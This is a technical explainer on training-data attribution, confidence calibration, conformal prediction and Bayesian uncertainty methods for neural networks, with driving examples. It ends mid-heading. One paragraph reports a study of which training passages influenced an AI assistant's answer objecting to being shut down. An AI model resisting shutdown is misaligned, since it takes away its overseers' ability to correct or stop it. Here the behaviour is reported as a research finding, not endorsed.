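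This reply is good for some purposes, such as finding bad labels. An engineer doing that needs to know which images the finished network depends on, and Bae and colleagues show that their quantity can identify mislabelled examples. But that quantity does not show that the error would never have occurred without the top-ranked image. Deleting the image and retraining from scratch may well produce the same error.

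### Making attribution affordable

Engineers often want to remove a group of examples rather than one. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) therefore tests whether scores predict a network's output after training on a random subset of the data. It adds up the scores of the examples in each subset, ranks the subsets by these sums, and compares the ranking with the outputs of networks trained on those subsets. The rank correlation is called the linear datamodeling score. An earlier method, datamodels, fits its scores directly to such training results. It does well on this test but may require training tens of thousands of networks.

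TRAK needs only a handful of trained networks. It treats a network's output as a linear function of the weights near their final values, which lets it represent each example by its gradient. It multiplies the gradients by a random matrix to shorten them while roughly preserving how similar they are to each other. TRAK then applies a formula known to work for logistic regression, averages the results over several networks trained on random parts of the data, and sets small scores to zero. Its predictions were about as good as those of datamodels and took less than a hundredth of the computation on average.

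For language models, the Hessian is the main obstacle. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) approximated it one layer at a time with EK-FAC, which builds each layer's part from two much smaller grids. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two grids of a million numbers each replace one with a trillion. They also reused each training gradient for dozens of queries. These methods let them study models with up to 52 billion weights, although they could search only a fraction of the training text.

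One query concerned an AI assistant that objected to being shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages only shared phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing". In the largest model, the most influential passages shared the answer's theme, and the top passage came from a story about a lonely ship's computer. Influence was usually spread over many passages, so most outputs had no single source. Influence also fell almost to zero when the key phrases appeared in reverse order.

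### Accuracy and cost in recent work

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes each training example's influence exactly. It works backwards through every step of training and adds up the effect that each example had on the final output. The random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, stay fixed, so the result applies to this particular network rather than an average over possible ones. When a random 1% of the images was removed from the training data of a network for small photographs, the predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the real ones, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate when as much as 20% of the data was removed.

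MAGIC largely fixes the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining, but each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. For the small photographs, a query took 15 minutes on one processor. TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times longer for a single query, but their total computation hardly grows with more queries, while MAGIC's grows in proportion. MAGIC is impractical for explaining a single sentence from a large language model, because that would take several times the computation of training the model.

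Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, present software that runs approximate methods on models with 110 billion weights, using four processors. They checked its accuracy on a much smaller model, GPT-2, by retraining it with one passage removed at a time. The best method reached a correlation of 0.845 and took less time than MAGIC, which reached 0.833. The test used only 512 short passages, about 65,000 words and word pieces in all, whereas large language models train on trillions. No one can check the estimates by retraining at that scale.

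Other methods avoid this calculation. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train the model slightly to make its own output more or less likely, then look for the training examples whose loss changes most. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) trains a separate model to represent examples so that comparing their representations predicts influence, and reports better results than a leading gradient method on a small language model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete view of the data's influence.

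### Do the top-ranked examples contain the fact?

A high score is most convincing when the training example is visibly related to the output. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this with facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They trained one model on English Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that mention both halves of a fact. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mention only one half. The full model had learned about a fifth of 3,221 facts, and the filtered model had not learned 261 of these. The removed sentences clearly mattered for those 261 facts, so a good attribution method should rank them highly.

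At best, 26% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, or 35% with another collection of text. For one method, 66% of the top sentences in the Wikipedia test mentioned only one half, such as Warsaw without Poland. Attribution did better on some grammatical patterns, where up to 86% of the top sentences contained the pattern.

The scores may be right despite the low figures for facts. A model may predict "Warsaw" partly because the word appeared often in its training data, in which case sentences that don't mention Poland did contribute. Many facts also survived the filtering, so the model must have learned them from less direct evidence. Whether or not the scores are right, an engineer looking for the sentence that states a falsehood may not find it near the top of the list.

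### Finding the same words

A simpler method is to search the training data for the text of the output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces a language model's output back to matching passages in trillions of training tokens (words and word pieces). It uses an index that lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. Because the list is sorted, a computer can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the range it searches, and 40 halvings are enough for a trillion positions. OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of the output that occur word for word in the training text, then uses BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, to rank the documents that contain them.

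A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that they caused the output. The model might have written the same sentence without that document. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a language model's moral judgements and found that 86% of the matched text was in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in the decision itself. Small changes in wording can also make a source hard to find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace performed poorly on longer pieces of code with renamed variables, because each new name breaks the match into short fragments that many files share.

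Keyword search can still be better for finding a stated fact. Sindlinger and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which BM25 found supporting sentences more reliably than attribution did. BM25 did worse on facts in their own main test, but that test compared a right answer with a wrong one, so BM25 had little to match except the name that differed.

### Errors with and without a culprit

Wrong labels are the easiest errors to trace. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10% of the emails used to train a spam filter, then ranked all the emails by the influence each had on its own loss. Checking them in this order found the flipped labels sooner than checking those with the highest loss first. The filter was a logistic regression, for which the theory behind influence estimates holds, so results for a deep network could be worse.

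A falsehood that appears many times in the training data can also be traced, but not by removing one copy at a time, because deleting one of a thousand copies changes almost nothing. Identical copies receive identical influence scores, so they should appear together in the ranking, and a text search can find them all. Predicting the effect of removing every copy is harder. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that adding up individual scores can miss the joint effects of examples. TRAK's use of random subsets of the data helps when there are few copies. A random half of the data omits both of two copies about a quarter of the time, but all of ten copies only about one time in a thousand.

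Some errors come from chance. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image network 50 times on identical data, and the resulting models differed in accuracy on pixelated images. No training example can explain why one model fails on an image that another gets right, although MAGIC could estimate how the data affected either model.

An example that was missing from the training data cannot appear in any ranking. Koh and Liang created such a case with a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital. The original data included 24 children, three of whom had returned. After Koh and Liang removed 20 who had not, the model made errors on many other children. Influence functions ranked the four remaining children highest, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. That ranking would have led an engineer to the right group, but not to the 20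 missing records that caused the errors.

If the training set contains no pedestrians in rain ponchos, the top-ranked images for an error on one might show tents or traffic signs, all with correct labels. The formula with its sign reversed can estimate whether adding a poncho image would help, but someone must first think to test such an image.

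## Why a network's confidence score is unreliable, and what recalibration repairs

A drop in the network's confidence could warn of objects the car's engineers never thought of, such as rain ponchos. Softmax confidence is the easiest such signal to obtain because every classifier already computes it, but it can stay high for unfamiliar images. It depends only on the differences between logits, and ordinary training does nothing to keep those differences small for such images.

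With two classes, the confidence depends on a single number, the gap $g$ between the higher logit and the lower one:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

With two classes, a gap of 1 between the network's raw scores gives 73% confidence, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. The weights produce some gap for any input, even a moose that belongs to neither class, and the confidence depends only on that gap.

### Confidence far from the training data

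For a large class of networks, the gap grows without limit as the input moves away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. ReLU is a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so a ReLU neuron either outputs zero (off) or passes on its weighted sum unchanged (on). As long as no neuron switches on or off, the logits are a linear function of the input, $Vx + a$. The patterns of on and off neurons divide the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$.

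Now multiply every pixel value of an image $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. The input moves outward along a straight ray. Since the regions are convex and finite in number, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the logits of two classes is

$$\alpha\,(v_1 - v_2)\cdot x + (a_1 - a_2)$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the rows of $V$ for those classes. This is a straight line in $\alpha$. If the gap is $0.9\alpha + 0.1$, for example, it equals 1 at $\alpha = 1$ and 10 at $\alpha = 11$, so confidence rises from 73% to 99.995% and keeps approaching 100%. If the slope is negative, confidence in the other class approaches 100% instead. The theorem holds for almost every starting image, provided that no region's $V$ has two identical rows, which would hardly ever happen in a normally trained network.

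The theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because pixel values have a maximum and an image therefore cannot be scaled up indefinitely. A photo of a moose in daylight has ordinary pixel values, so the theorem does not prove that the network will be confident about it. But it does show that nothing in the design of a ReLU network makes confidence fall as inputs become stranger.

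Some other network designs do become less confident far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each unit responds to the distance between the input and one training example, and the response fades to zero as the distance grows. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so a network with four classes gives each about 25%. Hein and colleagues tried to get similar behaviour from ReLU networks by also training them on noise images and penalising high confidence on those images. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated collections of photographs, and kept the error on the original task about the same. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class whose probability provably dominates far from the data. Bayesian corrections to the last layer also address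 this overconfidence.

### Expected calibration error

Confidence can also be wrong on familiar images. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort a network's answers into bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

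Here is the calculation for 1,000 images.

| Confidence bin | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 70% | 200 | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 1 point |
| 70% to 90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 3 points |
| Over 90% | 500 | 97% | 89% | 8 points | 4 points |

The ECE is 8 percentage points. This network is overconfident in every bin, but an underconfident network can have the same ECE. *V-ECE* (2026) therefore splits calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part that add up to the total.

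A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not guarantee that confidence scores are useful. A network that assigns 70% confidence to every image and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its scores cannot help identify the wrong answers. Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel within a bin. If a network reports 80% confidence but is right 90% of the time by day and 70% at night, a test set with equal numbers of day and night images will show no calibration error in that bin.

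The number of bins also affects the result, as Gillis and Trappenberg note. With many narrow bins, chance differences between confidence and accuracy count as miscalibration. If a bin holds ten answers at 80% confidence, a perfectly calibrated network will get exactly eight right only 30% of the time. For this reason, researchers often also report the average logarithmic loss, which is lower when a network is better calibrated and when it better separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

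### From overconfidence to underconfidence

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) made overconfidence widely known with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They compared LeNet, a small network designed in the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on photographs of 100 kinds of object. The ResNet was more accurate, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for LeNet. Most of the other networks they tested had an ECE of between 4 and 10 points.

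The logarithmic loss is probably part of the reason. Once a network labels nearly every training image correctly, training can still lower the loss by widening the gaps between logits. For example, raising the probability of the correct class from 90% to 99% cuts the loss on an image from 0.105 to 0.010. On new images, some of the wide gaps favour the wrong class. In one training run, the network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its logarithmic loss on the test images got worse. Guo and colleagues also found higher ECE in deeper and wider networks and in those trained with a weaker penalty on large weights, though they do not claim to have shown causes. Overfitting is not the whole explanation, because *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites a proof that logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, can be overconfident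 even with few weights and plenty of data.

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image classifiers in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* and found that several of the newest were both more accurate and better calibrated than older ones. New networks that did not use convolution, the reuse of one small set of weights across the image, were among the best calibrated. More training data did not explain this, since one type of network had an ECE of about 1.85 points after recalibration whether it had first trained on 1.3 million images or 300 million.

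By 2025, some accurate networks were underconfident rather than overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) report in *Beyond Overconfidence* that ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, labelled 86.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4 points because its confidence was too low. An older vision transformer labelled 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 3.8 points. Altered or unusual images usually make networks more overconfident, which partly offset the newer networks' underconfidence. On a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, the newer networks' ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while the older networks' ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points.

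Newer networks can still become less well calibrated under distribution shift. When Hekler and colleagues retrained them on photographs of skin lesions and then altered the test images, calibration got worse along with accuracy, as it had in older networks. An engineer therefore cannot infer a network's calibration on medical or road images from its results on ImageNet.

Recent measurements on road images vary even more. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in other conditions without retraining. The table gives the ECE in percentage points for three of the detectors.

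| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.2 | 24.4 | 28.4 | 23.7 | 25.6 |
| DETR | 43.8 | 53.1 | 54.8 | 53.9 | 57.9 |

DETR was inaccurate even in clear weather, so its figures may reflect unsuitable training more than its design. YOLO11m was slightly better calibrated at night than in daylight, but it detected only 36% of the people in the night images, compared with 55% on the clear test set. A detector's ECE counts only the objects it reports, so a pedestrian it misses adds nothing to the error. A detector can also lower its ECE by reporting many boxes with near-zero confidence, because almost all of them are wrong, as their confidence implies.

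### Dividing the logits by a temperature

Temperature scaling corrects a network's average over- or underconfidence by dividing every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax. With two classes, a gap of 4 between the logits gives 98% confidence. Dividing by a temperature of 2 reduces the gap to 2 and the confidence to 88%. Temperatures below 1 raise confidence.

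Engineers choose the temperature using a calibration set of labelled images that the network did not train on. They keep the weights fixed and look for the $T$ that gives the lowest average logarithmic loss on those images. Suppose all 100 images in a calibration set have a gap of 4, and the network labels 88 of them correctly. At $T = 1$, its confidence is 98% and the loss is 0.50, mostly from the 12 mistakes. At $T = 2$, its confidence is 88%, which matches its accuracy, and the loss falls to 0.37, close to its minimum. Real images have many different gaps, but engineers must use the same temperature for all of them.

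In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE from 16.5 points to 1.3, and finding the temperature took a fraction of a second. A more flexible method, which mixes the logits using a full grid of adjustable weights, raised the ECE to 25.5 because it overfitted the small calibration set. Temperature scaling also corrects underconfidence. It reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4 points to 1.6, below the 2.1 that the older vision transformer reached after temperature scaling.

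Dividing the logits by a positive temperature keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy do not change. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that no other linear adjustment of the logits leaves every predicted label unchanged. It also notes that if the network makes no mistakes on the calibration set, which can easily happen when the set is small, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero. A temperature near zero would give every answer close to 100% confidence. Engineers can prevent this by not allowing temperatures below 1, but then they cannot correct an underconfident network like ConvNeXt.

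Temperature scaling does not help the network recognise an unfamiliar input, because it uses only the logits. If images of a cyclist and a moose produce the same logits, they get the same confidence at every temperature. With two classes, temperature scaling also preserves the ranking of images by confidence, so flagging the least confident 5% of answers selects the same images before and after scaling. It also does not help with the inputs in Hein and colleagues' theorem, because a gap between logits that grows without limit still does so after division by a fixed temperature.

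### Recalibration after the conditions change

A temperature is fitted to the kind of images in the calibration set and may not work on others. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of networks for satellite images, a temperature chosen on clear images barely changed the ECE on cloudy ones, which went from 40.0 to 40.3 points. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) also reports that temperature scaling did not help on degraded photographs, and explains that the method redistributes probability but cannot create a missing signal.

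Correcting underconfidence can do harm after a shift. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), two networks that look for disease in chest X-rays were underconfident on their original data, so the best temperatures were between 0.75 and 0.82. Dividing the logits by 0.75 widens a gap of 2 to 2.67 and raises confidence from 88% to 94%. When the researchers used these temperatures on X-rays from another collection, ECE rose in some cases and fell in others, but confidence in wrong answers consistently rose. Similarly, Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised the ECE of EVA, one of the newer ImageNet networks, by 1.8 and 3.4 points at the two most severe levels of image corruption. Temperature scaling still helped the older ResNet and vision transformer on two shifted collections of real photographs.

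Even successful recalibration does not correct a network's errors. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment on foggy street scenes in which a more flexible recalibration method improved a detector's calibration, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that recalibration does not enable a network to account for epistemic uncertainty, and they rate ensembles of separately trained networks above recalibration when the input data differ from the training data.

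### Returning a set of labels

Conformal prediction uses the network's probabilities, without correcting them, to choose a set of labels, and it guarantees how often the set will contain the true one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the method. For example, engineers with a calibration set of 999 labelled images might accept that 10% of the label sets miss the true label.

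1. They give each calibration image a score, which is one minus the probability that the network assigned to the true label. A high score means that the network was badly wrong.
2. They sort the 999 scores and take the 900th smallest as the cut-off.
3. For each new image, they calculate the score that every possible label would have if it were the true one.
4. They return all labels whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

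If the cut-off is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 15%. An image with 84% for pedestrian, 11% for cyclist and 4% for traffic sign gets the set {pedestrian}. A blurred image with 48%, 40% and 12% for the same labels gets {pedestrian, cyclist}. The size of the set is a rough measure of uncertainty.

The guarantee assumes only that the images are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) defines this formally as the condition that shuffling the data leaves their joint probability unchanged. Independent draws from one source satisfy this condition, though exchangeability is slightly weaker.

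The new image's score, calculated with its true label, can be ranked together with the 999 calibration scores. If all 1,000 images are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest. In that case it is no higher than the cut-off, which is the 900th smallest of the other 999 scores, and the set contains the true label. If its rank is 901 or higher, it is above the cut-off and the set misses the label. The label coverage, which is the share of sets that contain the true label, is therefore 90% on average. For $n$ calibration images and an error target $\alpha$, the cut-off is the calibration score with rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.

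This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the network, so the guarantee holds even for a useless one. But a useless network needs large sets to reach 90%, and a set with every possible label gives the braking software no information. The low error rates that matter for safety also require larger sets and many calibration images. With an error target of 0.1%, the cut-off would be the 999th smallest score, which is the worst in the calibration set. With any lower target, 999 images are too few to provide a cut-off, and every set has to contain all the labels.

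### An average over whom?

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new images. Engineers who draw an unusually easy calibration set will get a cut-off that is too low. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, about 1,000 calibration images usually give label coverage between 88% and 92%.

The average can also hide a group for which the method always fails. If nine in ten objects on the road are vehicles or signs and the rest are pedestrians, label coverage is exactly 90% when the sets always contain the true label for vehicles and signs but never for pedestrians. The proof does not rule this out because it treats all 1,000 ranks alike, regardless of which images hold the highest. A guarantee for every individual input is impossible in general without further assumptions.

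Engineers can get a coverage guarantee for each group by calibrating each one separately. With one cut-off for day images and another for night images, the label sets in both groups contain the true label at least 90% of the time on average. The true class of a new image is unknown, so to get a guarantee for each class, engineers compare each candidate label with the cut-off for its own class. On average, at least 90% of pedestrians will then have "pedestrian" in their set. Each cut-off needs its own calibration images, at least nine for 90% coverage. With only eight pedestrians, the formula requires the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so engineers must include "pedestrian" in every set to keep the guarantee.

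A different score can make the sets fairer without requiring groups to be defined. In adaptive prediction sets, the score is the sum of the probabilities from the top label down to the true one. For the blurred image above, the score would be 0.88 if the object were a cyclist. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that the simpler score gives the smallest sets on average but tends to miss the true label too often in difficult groups. Adaptive sets are meant to avoid this, although their guarantee still holds only on average.

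Neither score can produce a set containing the correct label for the moose, because "moose" is not on the list. Conformal prediction can instead turn an outlier detector's score into an alarm that goes off for at most 10% of ordinary images, but it does not guarantee that the alarm will go off for a moose.

### What remains of the guarantee under shift

If the calibration images show summer roads and the car drives through snow, the new image is no longer exchangeable with the others. Its score is more likely to rank near the top, and *Conformal Prediction for Causal Effects of Continuous Treatments* (2024) notes that the guarantee can then fail. If 30% of the true labels in snow have scores above the summer cut-off, label coverage drops to 70% without any indication in the output.

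When engineers know how the mix of inputs has changed, they can restore the guarantee by weighting the calibration scores. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, half the scans in a calibration set come from infants and half from adults, but only 5% of later patients are infants. Each adult's score should then count 19 times as much as each infant's when engineers set the cut-off. This works only if the relation between scans and diseases stays the same within each group. The calibration set must also include every kind of case that will occur, because weighting cannot make up for missing cases, such as snow scenes.

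For gradual changes, engineers can give recent cases more weight. Let $\epsilon_i$ measure how far the conditions behind calibration case $i$ differ from the present ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $\tilde w_i$ be the weight of that case. Label coverage is then at least

$$1 - \alpha - 2\sum_{i} \tilde w_i\,\epsilon_i$$

If every difference is at most 0.02, a 90% target for label coverage still guarantees 86%. Engineers never know the actual differences exactly, so they must guess how quickly conditions change. Using only the latest 100 cases keeps the cut-off current but makes it less stable. Coverage then typically falls between about 84% and 96%, even when conditions don't change.

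Engineers can also adjust the cut-off after every case, without estimating the shift. For a 10% target, they might raise it by 0.009 whenever a set misses the true label and lower it by 0.001 whenever a set contains it. These adjustments balance only if one set in ten is a miss. If misses are more common, the cut-off rises and the sets grow, if necessary until they contain every label. The long-run error rate therefore approaches 10% under any kind of shift, as long as the true label is on the list. But this is an average over time, so the sets can still miss often during the first hour of snow and rarely on clear days. The method also requires the true label after each prediction. A weather service gets it the next day, but a car that mislabels a pedestrian and drives on may never get it.

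## Bayesian approximations

Recalibration and conformal prediction both start from the output of a single trained network. Many other networks would fit the same training images equally well but might classify a new image, such as one of a moose, differently. Bayesian methods are designed to measure that disagreement. Ideally, engineers would consider every possible setting of the weights, calculate how probable each one is given the training data, and average the predictions in proportion to those probabilities.

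### The average over all networks

The posterior is the probability distribution over the weights $\phi$ once the training data $D$ are taken into account. By Bayes' theorem,

$$p(\phi\mid D) = \frac{p(D\mid \phi)\,p(\phi)}{p(D)}$$

The prior $p(\phi)$ describes how plausible different weights are before seeing the data, and is usually a normal distribution centred on zero for each weight. The likelihood $p(D\mid\phi)$ is the probability that a network with weights $\phi$ assigns to all the correct labels together, so its logarithm is minus the total log loss. If two networks have average losses of 0.100 and 0.101 on 10,000 images, their total losses differ by 10. If their prior densities are equal, the one with the lower loss is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable given the data.

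The prediction for a new image $x$ is the posterior predictive:

$$p(y\mid x, D) = \int p(y\mid x,\phi)\,p(\phi\mid D)\,d\phi$$

If a network had only three possible weight settings, with posterior probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and they assigned "pedestrian" probabilities of 90%, 60% and 10%, the weighted average would be 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.65, or 65%.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. Even with only ten possible values per weight, a network with a million weights has 10^1,000,000 possible settings, too many to sum over. Drawing settings at random from the prior does not help, because almost all of them label the training images badly and contribute next to nothing to the integral. There is no exact formula either, since each layer feeds its output through the next. *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) still calls exact computation of the posterior generally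 infeasible for modern deep networks. All practical methods therefore approximate it.

### Variational inference

Variational inference approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution $q$, adjusted to be as close to the posterior as its form allows. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell et al., 2015) introduced a version called Bayes by Backprop, which typically gives each weight its own normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$.

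The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log q(\phi) - \log p(\phi\mid D)$ over weights drawn from $q$. Substituting Bayes' theorem and rearranging gives

$$\log p(D) = \Big[\mathbb{E}_q \log p(D\mid\phi) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\phi)\big)\Big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\phi\mid D)\big)$$

The left side does not depend on $q$, so raising the bracketed term lowers the last term by the same amount. The bracketed term is the evidence lower bound. It rises as networks drawn from $q$ fit the labels better and falls as $q$ moves further from the prior. A computer can estimate both parts without knowing the posterior. Training repeats four steps.

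1. For each weight, draw a random number $\epsilon_i$ from a standard bell curve.
2. Set the weight to $\mu_i + \sigma_i\epsilon_i$. With a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a draw of 1.2, the weight is 0.62.
3. Run the resulting network on a batch of training images and estimate the bound.
4. Move every $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ a small step in the direction that raises the bound.

Writing the weight this way confines the randomness to $\epsilon_i$, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust the mean and the standard deviation. The prediction is the average output of several networks drawn from $q$.

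The method doubles the number of values to learn, and Blundell and colleagues found that each training step took about twice as long as with dropout, a standard technique against overfitting. On handwritten digits, their largest network had an error rate of 1.32%, compared with 1.36% for dropout and 1.88% for ordinary training. These figures measure only accuracy, but in a small curve-fitting test, the spread of predictions widened where there were no data, while an ordinary network still gave confident predictions there.

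Repeated passes are slow on a small processor in a car. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) replaces them with one pass that carries a mean and a variance through every layer. For example, multiplying a weight of 0.5 ± 0.1 by an independent neuron output of 2 ± 0.2 gives a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.22. On embedded processors, the single pass was several orders of magnitude faster than a simple sampling implementation. But it approximates the result of variational inference, so the errors in $q$ also affect its estimates.

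The most important of these errors comes from treating the weights as independent. Suppose two weights each have a posterior standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.9, because the training images determine their sum fairly well but not their difference. The best independent Gaussians each have a variance of only 0.19. If the prediction for an unfamiliar image depends on the difference between the weights, its true variance is 3.8, but the approximation gives 0.38.

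*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) offers software that also models correlations between weights. In a regression problem with ten weights, modelling these correlations fully reduced the KL divergence between the approximate and exact posteriors from 3.19 to 0.84. A partial version meant to lie in between gave 4.25, so added flexibility did not reliably help.

The posterior has many regions of good weight settings, but a single bell curve per weight describes only one of them. Laplace and SWAG, which need less computation, have the same limitation because they fit a bell-shaped distribution around the result of one training run. This is one reason ensembles of separately trained networks often do better.

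### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons, such as 10%, at each training step so that the network does not rely on any one of them. Engineers usually turn it off after training. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposes leaving it on. The network then processes the same image many times with different neurons missing, and engineers average the outputs and use their spread to measure uncertainty. If five passes give "pedestrian" 90%, 85%, 40%, 95% and 70%, the prediction is 76%, but the wide spread suggests that it may be unreliable.

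Gal and Ghahramani justify this as a form of variational inference. Switching off a neuron is the same as setting its outgoing weights to zero, so each pass uses different weights drawn from a distribution $q$. They show that ordinary dropout training with a penalty on large weights approximately fits $q$ to the posterior of a related model, the deep Gaussian process. The method needs no extra weights and no change to a network already trained with dropout, and the passes can run in parallel.

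In one experiment, Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii and used them to predict values far beyond the data. The predictions were nonsense with and without the new method, but the spread of the dropout passes showed that the predictions were uncertain.

### Does the spread shrink as data grow?

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training set grows. Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the spread of dropout predictions need not shrink if the dropout rate is fixed. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives a short proof. Copying every training example a thousand times leaves the average loss unchanged for every weight setting, so the best weights and the spread across dropout passes also stay the same. A Bayesian calculation that counted the copies as new observations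 would become far more certain.

They admit that the example is somewhat contrived, since nobody learns much from copies. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, show the same problem with ordinary data. They take the simplest possible network, which adds up $K$ weights and drops each one with probability $p$, and train it to predict a quantity whose average in the data is $\bar y$. After training, the variance of its output is

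$$\frac{K\,p(1-p)\,\bar y^2}{\big(K(1-p)+p\big)^2}$$

This formula does not include the number of training examples, so with 500 weights, a dropout rate of 0.5 and an average distance of 10 metres, the standard deviation is 0.45 metres whether the network was trained on a hundred examples or a million. Lowering the dropout rate to 0.2 halves it to 0.22 metres. The standard deviation also grows with the average distance, so at 100 metres and a rate of 0.5 it would be 4.5 metres. Verdoja and Kyrki found the same dependence on the dropout rate and the size of the output in a larger, nonlinear network.

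The main reply is that the network should learn its dropout rate during training. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), who propose a method for this in *Concrete Dropout*, concede that a fixed rate is a flaw, because the network can then reduce the spread of its predictions only by shrinking its weights, which makes it fit the data worse. In their method, one part of the loss pulls the rate towards 0.5, but its influence fades as examples accumulate, and the rest of the loss favours a lower rate. In a test on a noisy straight line, the learned rates fell from nearly 0.5 with 10 examples to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. The epistemic uncertainty fell with them, and the estimate of the noise approached its true value.

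Osband and colleagues accept this as an improvement but note that it doesn't guarantee how fast the error shrinks. The reply answers the objection for learned dropout rates but not for fixed ones. *Rate-In* (2024) describes fixed rates as the typical practice and tries to replace them by adapting the rates at prediction time.

Choosing a good fixed rate is also difficult. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) found that a rate of 0.1 worked best on small photographs but badly on ImageNet, which required 0.05. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) adds that each layer may need its own rate, that there is no firm rule for finding it, and that the passes tend to resemble each other.

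Le Folgoc and colleagues go further and argue that Monte Carlo dropout is essentially not Bayesian. A network with ten weights has only $2^{10}$, or 1,024, dropout patterns, and in their regression test none of these matched the true model, so the method gave it a probability of zero. This is not a serious problem on its own, since any finite collection of networks will probably miss the exact truth. Their more serious objection is that the 1,024 settings are always the trained weights with some replaced by zeros, so the differences between them need not reflect how uncertain the weights remain given the data.

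### Uncertainty between two groups of examples

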